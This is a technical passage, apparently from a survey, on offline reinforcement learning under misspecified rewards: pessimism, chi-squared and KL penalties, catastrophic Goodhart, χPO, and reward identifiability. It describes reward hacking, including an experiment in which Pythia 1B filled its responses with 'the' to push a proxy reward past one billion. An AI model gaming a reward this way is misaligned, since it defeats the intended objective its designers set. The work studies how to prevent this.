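The four-action example from the first section illustrates this. Suppose an algorithm scores each action by its specified reward minus 2/√n. The table gives the scores for a log of 1,000 records and a log of 100,000 records in the same proportions.

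| Action | Intended reward | Specified reward | Score with 1,000 records | Score with 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

With 1,000 records, C appears only ten times and loses 0.63 to the penalty. The algorithm picks B, which has the highest intended reward of the three. With 100,000 records, C appears 1,000 times and loses only 0.06, so the algorithm picks C and earns nothing. The change happens at about 3,100 records, of which about 31 are of C. The penalty shrinks with data and the misspecification does not. (D, which has no records, gets the lowest possible score in both cases.)

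The smaller log gave a good result by coincidence. The action with the wrong reward happened to be rare, so a penalty meant to guard against unlucky samples also excluded it. If A's specified reward is 0.9, as in the changed version of the example, the algorithm picks A until the log reaches about 30,000 records and then switches to C. It never picks B, because A has a higher specified reward and more records.

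Designers could raise the penalty. With a multiplier of 20 instead of 2, the algorithm would not switch to C until the log had about 314,000 records. But the right multiplier is hard to find without knowing the intended reward. With 1,000 records, the algorithm picks C if the multiplier is below about 1.1, B if it is between 1.1 and 20, and A if it is above 20. Even when the reward was correct, *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* found pessimistic value iteration highly sensitive to this setting in a toy example.

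A very large multiplier makes the algorithm choose the most common action, whatever its reward. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, identify one-step problems in which this rule works better than choosing the action with the best pessimistic score. For example, if the logging policy chooses the best action more than half the time, the chance that some other action is more common in the log falls very quickly as the log grows. The rule ignores rewards, so misspecification cannot affect it, but it also can't improve on a common mistake. In the four-action example, it would choose A. Another option is to penalise departures from the logging policy. These penalties depend on an action's share of the log, so they need not fade as the log grows.

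### How pessimism keeps a policy within the records

With some logs, pessimism does protect against wrong rewards, regardless of the number of records. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that simulated robots could learn to move well from rewards that were zero, random or reversed. They then proved a theorem about such logs.

Their explanation is that a pessimistic algorithm gives low values to everything outside the log, so it favours policies that can remain inside it over the long run. They call this tendency a *survival instinct*. Let c(s, a) equal 1 if the logging process never produces action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

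maximise J_specified(π) subject to J_c(π) = 0,

even though nobody has written the constraint into the algorithm. In other words, it finds the policy with the highest specified return among those that never leave the records.

The proof considers all the rewards that agree with the log but differ outside it. Since all of them are consistent with the log, a pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under every one within some range. One of these rewards matches the specified reward inside the log and gives a large penalty for every step outside it, so a policy that does well under it must rarely step outside the log.

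The penalty for leaving the records has to be large enough to keep the policy within them. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and all labels lie between −1 and 1. One policy stays within the records forever but receives the worst label, −1, at every step, for a total of −10. Another receives the best label, 1, for three steps, worth 2.71 in total, and then leaves the records permanently. If the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every later step, the second policy's total is −4.58 and the algorithm chooses it. If it assumes −2, the total is −11.87 and the algorithm chooses the first policy. The theorem requires a lower assumed reward outside the records when the designers allow the policy less time there.

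Copying recorded actions does not have the same effect. If a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to fall, the log still contains the step that led to the stop, and a robot that imitates this step ends up in a situation the log does not cover. Li and colleagues show the difference in a small grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. The people collecting the data ended an attempt early if it touched the lava, while an attempt that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Imitation failed in this grid, but pessimistic value iteration found the key with zero, random and reversed rewards, because going to the key kept it within the recorded data longest.

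### When the log makes up for a wrong reward

Staying within the log is useful only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. A log has it with respect to a set of possible specified rewards if, for every reward in the set, any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem falls short of the best policy's intended return by at most ε plus an amount that vanishes as the solution becomes exact. They define the strength of the bias as 1/ε, so an infinitely strong bias means no loss. The theorem bounds the regret of a pessimistic algorithm by ε plus terms that go to zero as the log grows and the pessimism increases.

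One example comes from *reward shaping*, in which designers add a bonus for progress to speed up learning. Suppose they choose a function h of the state and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −h at the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. In this case, any log is infinitely biased in favour of the intended reward. If the specified reward instead differs from a shaped version of the intended one by at most ε₁ on everything in the log, the loss is at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ), even if the difference is much larger outside the log. With ε₁ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

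Expert data have an infinite positive bias with respect to every reward. If the best policy produced the whole log, a learned policy can stay within the log only by acting as that policy does, so the reward labels make no difference. If a slightly worse policy produced the log and always took the same action in the same state, the loss is roughly the amount by which that policy falls short of the best one. Consistency matters because an expert who makes a terrible choice once in a thousand decisions puts that choice in the log, where a wrong reward can favour it. Imitating such an expert would usually work well, but optimising a wrong reward on the expert's records might not.

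Records from non-experts can also have a positive bias if longer records are better ones. Longer records are better if data collection stops when something goes wrong, as it did in the grid. According to Li and colleagues, it is enough that either every recorded reward is close to the maximum or no recorded action rules out a good result later. Records from a mediocre driver whose instructor always takes over before an accident could satisfy the second condition.

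The log in the four-action example does not provide this protection, because C makes up 1% of it and a policy that always takes C therefore stays within the recorded data. If the logging policy had used only A and B, and B were the best action overall, even the worst possible reward could not have caused a loss of more than 0.3. This reverses the usual advice to collect varied data. A varied log is more likely to cover the best policy, which helps designers who have the right reward, but it also covers more bad policies that could score well under a wrong one.

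### "Doubly robust", and what that requires

Li and colleagues describe offline learning as *doubly robust*. If the log covers the best policy, a pessimistic algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy as long as either the reward is correct or the log has a positive bias. The term comes from policy evaluation methods that work if either of two estimates is accurate. Li and colleagues also prove that if a log contains only safe states, and some policy can stay within those states, the learned policy will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. Designers can ensure that the log contains only safe states by deleting the unsafe ones before training.

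Both results require information about the intended objective. Someone has to know which states are unsafe to delete them, and whether a bias is positive depends on the intended return of the policies that stay in the log. Li and colleagues estimate the bias by training on zero, random and reversed rewards and then measuring the true return of the resulting policies. That works in a benchmark, where researchers have the true reward, but a designer who could measure the true return would have less need for a specified reward. The theorem is more useful as advice about collecting data, since it may be easier to have competent people supervise the collection than to write down everything that matters to them.

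A log's bias can also run against the designers' intentions, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward will not then produce the right behaviour. A correct reward is enough in the limit of a large log that covers the best policy, but it can fail when good behaviour is missing from the log, or so rare that the penalty outweighs its higher reward. For example, a hospital's records on a patient often end when the patient goes home, so an algorithm that treats whatever follows the end of a record as unknown could favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. In goal-reaching tasks, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by treating success as a state that lasts forever, but that requires someone to mark which endings were successes. They also warn that offline learning may reproduce racial or gender biases in the data, and that relabelling the same records with a different reward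 cannot easily correct them.

The proofs also do not account for how hard it may be to find a policy that stays within the records. An algorithm with a limited neural network may fail to find such a policy even if one exists.

### Records with only a few reward labels

Sometimes the designers can measure the intended reward, but only for a small share of the records. A hospital might have a million treatment records but be able to contact only a few hundred of the patients a year later. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) study which records to label in this situation.

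They build on a method from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The designers fit a reward model to the labelled records, subtract a penalty for its uncertainty, and use the result to fill in the missing labels. They then run a pessimistic algorithm on the whole log. Pessimism thus enters twice, once for the rewards and once for the consequences of actions. (A cruder approach gives every unlabelled record a reward of zero. Zhang and colleagues note that this can be surprisingly effective, despite the errors it introduces.)

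For environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they bound the regret of the learned policy by

Γ_off + (2α / (1 − γ)) √E[σ(s, a)²].

The term Γ_off covers what the log leaves uncertain about the consequences of actions, and no choice of labels can reduce it. The other term covers uncertainty about the reward, where σ measures how little can be learned from the labels about a given state and action, and α is a multiplier that grows slowly with the number of labels. If each pair of state and action has its own feature, σ is about 1/√n, where n now counts only labelled records. The average is over the states and actions of the best policy, so labels are most valuable in situations that a good policy would encounter.

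The proof has three steps. First, the cautious reward model understates the best policy's return by at most the second term. Second, under the cautious rewards, the learned policy's return is within Γ_off of the best available. Third, the learned policy's true return is at least as high as its cautious one, so switching back to the true rewards adds no further loss. The argument is looser than the formula suggests where it makes Γ_off independent of the labels. To do so, Zhang and colleagues assume that the best policy under the cautious rewards stays within the recorded situations. They justify this on the grounds that pessimism keeps the learned policy there, but the assumption concerns the best policy under the cautious rewards, which is a different policy.

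Nobody knows in advance which situations the best policy would encounter, so the SURE method selects records to label where the reward model is uncertain and from which the current policy can reach states with high estimated value. In a simulated task with 48 states that satisfied the theory's assumptions, SURE needed 12 labels from a pool of 4,096 records to reach 95% of the return available with every label, while random selection needed 132. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the figures were 0.71% of the states for SURE and 7.06% for random selection. These tests used only correct labels, so they don't show how to handle incorrect ones.

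If the labels come from the specified reward, the second term of the bound still shrinks as labels accumulate, but the policy only approaches the one that is best by the specified reward. If the designers in the four-action example could instead measure the intended reward 25 times for each of A, B and C, and applied the same penalty of 2/√n, B would score 0.4, A 0.1 and C −0.4. Those 75 labels would be enough to choose B, although the 100,000 records of the specified reward were not. They would not help to evaluate D, because the log has no record of D to label.

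## Proofs about penalties for departing from logged behaviour

A penalty for departing from the logging policy can keep its strength in a log of any size, unlike a penalty based on record counts. Its protection against a misspecified reward depends on how it measures departures, how heavily it weighs them and the errors in that reward.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from the correlation that they use to define a proxy, which they measure under a base policy that could be the logging policy. They standardise the intended and specified rewards by subtracting each reward's average under the base policy and dividing by its standard deviation under that policy. The specified reward is *r-correlated* with the intended one if the product of the two standardised rewards averages r over the base policy's states and actions, and r is above zero. This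 definition puts no limit on errors in situations that the base policy never reaches, and only a loose limit on errors in situations it rarely reaches.

Their main theorem applies to any policy that keeps to states and actions the base policy sometimes visits:

gain in intended reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in specified reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

The gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. The first term in the brackets is the improvement the optimiser can see. The second is the largest part of that improvement that could come from errors in the reward. It grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, and it vanishes if the correlation is perfect. If the brackets come out positive, the intended reward must have risen. Maximising them is equivalent to maximising

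J_specified(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the specified reward.

The proof uses the error e = Z̃ − rZ. Under the base policy, e has an average of zero and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Under the new policy, its average is the sum of (μ_new − μ_base) × e over all states and actions. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by the standard deviation of e under the base policy times √χ², so the average of Z̃ can exceed r times the average of Z by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem. The bound is reached when the actions that the reward most overrates are exactly those that the new policy has made more common.

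### The guarantee in the four-action example

With the logging policy as the base, r is about 0.69 in the four-action example. The table gives all gains in standard deviations.

| Policy | χ² | Gain in specified reward | Guaranteed gain in intended reward | Actual gain in intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.67 | −0.78 | −1.98 | −0.71 |
| Always B | 1.56 | 1.11 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| Always C | 99 | 3.94 | −4.68 | −3.87 |

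With the penalty, B is the best of the three and the only one with a positive guarantee. The theorem does not cover D, because the logging policy never takes it.

A policy can also mix actions. The mixture with the highest guarantee takes B about 92% of the time and C about 8%. It earns 0.74 in intended reward, more than the logging policy's 0.612 but less than the 0.8 from always taking B. The theorem rules out a net loss, but the policy may still exploit the error in C's reward somewhat.

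When A's specified reward is 0.9, r is about −0.98 and the theorem does not apply. Designers who wrongly assumed that r was still 0.69 would calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.27 standard deviations from always taking A, but they would actually lose 0.71.

### Measuring the correlation

To estimate r, designers have to measure the intended reward on some of the base policy's records, and a small sample can give a wrong estimate. Suppose they measure it on 100 random records from the original four-action log. There is a 37% chance that none of these records involves C. In that case the sample contains only A and B, which both rewards rank in the same order, so the sample correlation is exactly 1. The formula then sets the penalty to zero, and the optimiser picks C.

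Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the intended reward, its correlation r with the intended reward is at least 1 − ε. In the four-action example ε is 0.55, so r is at least 0.45. This bound is useful if the labels record the intended reward. If they record what hurried annotators preferred, a low error on held-out labels implies a high correlation with those preferences, but the correlation with the intended reward remains unknown.

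Another approach is to let the designer choose r. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, recommend a low value for designers who want more protection and a high value for those who trust the specified reward. The guarantee still holds only if the chosen value describes the real relationship.

### The other rewards that fit the same correlation

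Liu, Sun and Zheng also sharpen the theorem. They consider every intended reward with a given correlation, average and standard deviation, and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. If G is the gain in specified reward, in standard deviations, their bound is

gain in intended reward ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

The new term, G², accounts for the part of the policy's departure that follows the specified reward. The effect of that part is known given r, so only the rest needs a safety margin. The guarantee rises from 0.29 to 0.34 for always taking B, and from −4.68 to −3.87, the actual result, for always taking C.

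The match for C arises because, with three recorded actions, only two intended rewards have the right correlation, average and standard deviation. One is the true reward, and the other makes A worth 0.55, B worth 0.67 and C worth 2.09. Whether C is a rare mistake or a rare opportunity therefore cannot be determined from the correlation alone. The policy with the best worst-case result across the two rewards takes C about 6% of the time as a hedge, and guarantees a gain of 0.88 standard deviations.

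Sometimes this uncertainty rules out any guaranteed gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee. One version of their construction has three equally common cases:

| Case | Specified reward | Intended reward | Another intended reward with the same correlation |
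|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| No choice available | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The correlation is 0.5. Always taking the first action when there is a choice raises the intended reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the original theorem guarantees only that the change is at least −0.60. Under the rewards in the last column, the same change in policy would do harm. A designer who knows only the correlation would have good reason to stay with the base policy.

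A weak correlation also limits how large the guarantee can be. It can never exceed (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², a factor of 0.63 when r is 0.9 and 0.15 when r is 0.3. (The paper's text describes this relationship the wrong way round, but the lemma has it right.)

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a suitable penalty weight exists in four small gridworlds. In each of ten training runs, it checked whether any weight on √χ² would rank a policy trained on the intended reward above both a safe starting policy and a policy that had learned to hack the specified reward during training. For policies that choose actions with probabilities based on their estimated values, such a weight existed in every run in one gridworld and in no run in the other three. For policies that usually take the action with the highest estimated value and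 occasionally a random one, such a weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs.

A little algebra shows that a suitable weight exists only if the policy trained on the intended reward gains more specified reward per unit of √χ² than the hacking policy does. In the four-action example, always taking B gains 0.88 per unit and always taking C gains 0.40, so a range of weights would work. If hacking requires only a small change in behaviour and good performance requires a large one, no weight will work. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that designers do no worse than the base policy, not that they get the best policy. The test ranks only three policies, so a penalised optimiser might find a fourth that does well.

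### Small changes that add up over a long task

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the action probabilities of the trained policy and the base policy at each step. In tasks with many steps, policies with similar action probabilities can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time, the two look similar at every step, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

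One proof shows that no penalty on average differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every task. The result covers KL, χ² and other divergences in a broad family, with any increasing function applied to the total. For any such penalty, there is a task with a long enough horizon in which the penalised objective favours a policy that does worse than the base policy.

With r = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the system in their construction spends three quarters of the time in states where the two rewards agree and the policy has no influence. It divides the remaining time equally between a good state and a bad state. The intended reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the specified reward is the reverse. On 1% of steps in the good state, the base policy takes an action that leads permanently to the bad state. A new policy takes that action on 2%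 of them.

This small change reduces the time spent in the good state from 12.5% to 8.3%. The specified reward rises by 0.083 and the intended reward falls by the same amount. The average χ² between the action probabilities is 0.0008. With the theorem's weight and square root, the penalty would be 0.025, too small to cancel the gain. The χ² between the occupancy measures is 0.028, which would give a penalty of 0.145, enough to outweigh the gain and rule out the new policy. If the horizon is longer and the two exit probabilities are proportionally smaller, the action penalty shrinks towards zero, but the time spent in the good state still falls by about a third.

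Part of the difference comes from averaging over steps. The discounted total of the KL divergences between action probabilities is 0.033 here, 100 times the average. This total is always at least as large as the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, which is 0.014 here. A penalty on the total would therefore detect drift that a penalty on the average misses.

Action and occupancy penalties coincide for a language model that writes a single response to a prompt. If the whole response counts as one action, they are identical for every divergence in the family. If each token counts as an action, the total action KL equals the occupancy KL, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when models use tools or hold long conversations, since the environment then also affects what happens next.

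Occupancy penalties are harder to apply because an occupancy measure depends on how the environment responds, whereas action probabilities can be read directly from the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues run both policies in a simulator, train a classifier to tell their steps apart, and use its confidence to estimate the ratio between the occupancy measures. A fixed log does not show which states a new policy would reach, so designers with only historical data would have to estimate this from the log, and errors in the estimate would weaken the guarantee.

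### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail even in a task with one step. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the specified reward as V + X, where V is the intended reward and X is the error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the error is very large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x increases. Financial returns are a familiar example. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, this probability falls much faster.

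Suppose the base policy produces an output with a specified reward of x with probability 1/x². A new policy produces that output with probability 10/x and otherwise behaves like the base policy.

| Specified reward x | Base probability | New probability | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0105 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 100 |

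The average specified reward rises by about 10 in every row if other outputs score near zero. But the KL divergence falls towards zero, because the new probability shrinks in proportion to 1/x while the log-ratio grows slowly. The χ² divergence stays near 100.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's specified reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average specified reward and any limit on KL divergence from the base policy, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If the intended reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence also gets almost the same average intended reward as the base policy. The average specified reward can therefore increase without limit while the average intended reward barely changes. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.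 It need not be reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because the intended reward may end up no lower than under the base policy.

The χ² penalty can also fail when the tail is heavy enough. If the base probability in the example were x^(−1.5) instead of 1/x², χ² would fall from about 1 at x = 10,000 to about 0.1 at x = 1,000,000, with the same gain in specified reward. This does not contradict the correlation theorem, which requires the specified reward to have a finite standard deviation, because the standard deviation is infinite when the tail is this heavy.

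The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to keep rising, and that this might still improve the intended reward. They are more worried about training that holds KL to a fixed target, since the optimiser could then give up quality in exchange for more extreme errors. Bounding the reward prevents the problem but can introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

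### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average intended reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the designers weaken the KL penalty, despite the errors.

In the first section's solution for the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp((V + X)/β), up to a constant. This factor equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so if V and X are independent, optimisation acts on each as if the other were absent. If they are also normal with an average of zero, and their standard deviations are 2 for V and 1 for X, the best policy has an average V of 4/β and an average X of 1/β. Four fifths of the gain in specified reward is then a real gain in V, no matter how weak the penalty is.

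Without independence, light tails are not enough. In the paper's counterexample, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4; otherwise there is no error. The error averages zero at every value of V, so the specified reward is unbiased. If someone keeps only outputs that score above a very high threshold, though, nearly all of them will be middling outputs with large errors. The average intended reward approaches 1 as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the highest values within the middling range are the most likely to pass the threshold.)

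The paper proves similar results for this kind of selection, and the team illustrated them in 2024 with artificial numbers. They drew up to 65,536 samples at a time, kept the one with the highest V + X, and recorded its V. With normally distributed errors, V kept rising as they drew more samples. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, V typically rose at first, then began to fall after a few hundred or a few thousand samples. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, V never rose much above zero.

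They also trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward that included a bonus for the word "the", designed to be heavy-tailed. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the specified reward passed one billion. This confirms that the failure can occur when someone builds a heavy tail into the reward, but not that ordinary reward models have one.

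### How heavy the tails of reward models are

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Llama 2 7B-chat to generate 16,000 shorter sequences for Starling to score.

The Pythia model's scores for random text were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores for the chat model's text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret because one outlier could be a sign of a heavy tail, but another statistical test was consistent with a light one. The chat model's text is the better guide, since nobody would use a generator of random tokens as a base policy.

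Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and an average reward only about 0.026 higher. With roughly the same KL divergence, a policy could instead produce only the two highest-scoring of every million ordinary chat model outputs, so exploiting this sequence would be an inefficient way to raise reward.

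These measurements suggest light tails in two fairly small models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues note that they measured the specified reward as a whole, and that the error could in principle have a heavy tail even if the total does not. But if the tails are light, heavy-tailed error cannot explain why optimising such reward models often makes responses worse. The researchers suspect that the error and the intended reward are not independent, because the features that raise the reward undeservedly also make responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

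### A chi-squared version of DPO

Huang and colleagues use the χ² divergence to change how a model learns from logged comparisons. In their method, *chi-squared preference optimisation* or χPO, the DPO loss stays almost the same. Let z be the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) for a response. Wherever DPO uses log z, χPO uses

φ(z) = z + log z.

It also limits the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so that no single comparison can have an extreme effect. The extra z corresponds to a χ² penalty and the logarithm to a KL penalty. A χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and then the step that lets DPO do without a reward model fails. The KL penalty prevents this, and the theoretical guarantee holds even if the KL penalty's weight is very small.

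The change limits how far a high reward can raise a response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ratio z can reach roughly e^(R/β) under a KL penalty, but only roughly 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

In an example from the paper, a safe response is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the designers don't know which is which. All other responses are worth 0. In a log of 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the reward model may favour the wrong one.

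Suppose it does, and β is 0.05. DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of 96%. χPO, with the same wrong rewards, gives it 0.5% and the safe response about 99%. DPO does better with a larger β, but even the best β gives the safe response only 94%, because a strong KL penalty also keeps more probability on the worthless common responses. Neither method can identify the valuable rare response, since the log contains no evidence about it.

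The general guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy π*. Leaving out constant factors, and with β chosen to suit π*, the regret is at most

V_max × e^(2R) × √(C(π*) × log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and V_max is an upper bound on the differences between implicit rewards. C is the coverage coefficient from the first section. In the example, C is 2 for always giving the safe response and 2,000 for always giving the valuable rare one, so competing with the safe response takes far fewer comparisons. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn, even when a good policy has excellent coverage.

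The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which near-certain choices give little information about how much the rewards differ. The proof also assumes that the logged responses come from the reference policy and that the network can represent the best penalised policy. The ideal β depends on the coverage of π*, which designers may not know. If they choose β without knowing it, the bound contains C² instead of C.

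The proof also assumes that all the preferences come from a single reward. Groups of people can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, which no single reward can explain. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences of this kind, no method can guarantee a good result from data that covers only one good policy. A version of χPO that repeatedly compares the policy's responses with one another has a guarantee, but only with wider coverage.

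If the preferences reflect the wrong reward, χPO's protection weakens as the log grows. The theorem uses a β proportional to 1/√n, on the grounds that more comparisons make the reward model more accurate and caution less necessary. In the four-action example, always taking B scores higher than always taking C under χPO's penalised objective only if β is above about 0.006. With enough comparisons based on the specified reward, β falls below this level and always taking C scores higher. The weight in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem depends on the correlation, not the number of records, but setting it correctly requires measurements of the intended reward.

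## Proofs about what data cannot reveal about the intended objective

Penalties and pessimism can guard against a misspecified reward only if designers know something about the intended one. Designers who cannot measure it might hope to infer it from people's logged behaviour or from which outcomes people preferred. A reward is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to determine it.

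In the four-action example, the log offers some evidence about the intended objective. People in that log take C only 1% of the time, although C has the highest specified reward. If they knew what they were doing, C's specified reward is probably wrong. How much more designers can learn from the log depends on what they are willing to assume about these people.

### Rewards that no amount of data can tell apart

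*Potential-based shaping* adds the bonus from the section on pessimism, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ set to zero where the task ends. It can make a reward look very different without changing the ranking of policies. Suppose a robot walks through three rooms in a row and earns 1 for entering the last, where the task ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 in the middle room and 0 in the others. Under the shaped reward, the robot earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering the middle room from the first, and 1 − 5 = −4 for then entering the last.

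Under the shaped reward, going on to the last room is still better than waiting in the middle room by 1 point, exactly as before, because waiting now loses 0.5 per step, or 5 in total if the robot waits forever. Someone reading the shaped reward might nevertheless conclude that the designers wanted to keep the robot out of the last room. The walk from the first room to the last has a return of 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped reward and 0.9 under the original. Neither demonstrations nor comparisons of complete runs from the first room can distinguish the two rewards. This does no harm, because the same behaviour is optimal under both. That remains true if the environment changes, provided the discount factor stays the same, a result that goes back to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999.

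*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what various kinds of data leave undetermined about the intended objective. In the table, "noisy" people make mistakes at random, but make worse mistakes less often, according to a known formula such as Bradley-Terry.

| Unlimited data | What the data leave open |
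|---|---|
| Demonstrations by people who always act optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the situations they visit, and almost anything elsewhere |
| Demonstrations by noisy people | Shaping, how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, and rewards in situations that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards in situations that nobody can reach |
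| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Only rewards for impossible events |

A judge's mistakes in comparing two runs are informative because their frequency depends on how much better one run is than the other. A judge who always picks the better run reveals the order but not the size of the difference. When outcomes depend on chance, the order may not be enough to choose between options. For example, knowing which of three outcomes is best, middling and worst does not settle whether the middling one is preferable to a coin toss between the other two. The advantage of noisy judges disappears if their mistakes do not follow the assumed formula.

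Most of these ambiguities are harmless if designers only want the best policy for the environment that produced the data. However, Skalse and colleagues caution that an optimiser that may not find the best policy also relies on the ranking of the other policies, which demonstrations of optimal behaviour do not determine.

### Reusing a learned reward in a changed environment

How a reward is divided among an action's outcomes matters when the probabilities of those outcomes change. Suppose an operation succeeds 90% of the time, and the intended reward is 1 for success and −4 for failure. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. A reward of 0 for success and 5 for failure also averages 0.5. If not operating is worth 0, surgeons with either reward would make the same decisions, so their decisions cannot reveal which reward they have.

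In a second hospital the operation succeeds only half the time. Its average reward there is −1.5 under the intended reward and 2.5 under the other one, so a system that had learned the other reward would wrongly recommend operating. Other divisions that fit the first hospital could give any average in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that, for demonstrations of the kinds in the table, a learned reward can fit the original data perfectly and still assign any average value to an action whose consequences have changed.

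The result holds only if the reward can vary with the outcome of an action, as it does here. Noisy comparisons would avoid this problem, because raters who compare a successful operation with a failed one reveal the separate value of each. They would still leave the reward undetermined in situations that occur in the second hospital but were impossible in the first.

### Separating goals from errors of planning

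All these results assume a known relationship between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and the *planner* p is whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. Data on behaviour show only p(R), the resulting behaviour.

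Any reward then fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore rewards and always produce that behaviour. The paper's other examples are just as odd and fit the data just as well. A person might plan perfectly, one step at a time, for a reward of 1 given for doing whatever that person does. Or the person might have the opposite of the reward we would attribute to them and always try to minimise it.

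A preference for simple explanations does not exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, and the odd pairs need only a few more lines than a program that describes only the behaviour. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a few lines, so simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

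A realistic account probably needs a much longer program, because it must specify where people go wrong and by how much. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic program is longer. They prove their results about the odd pairs, but the proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code.

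Data from more environments cannot show whether a person is maximising a reward or minimising its opposite, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment. Without assumptions about how the person plans, any policy the designers choose has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

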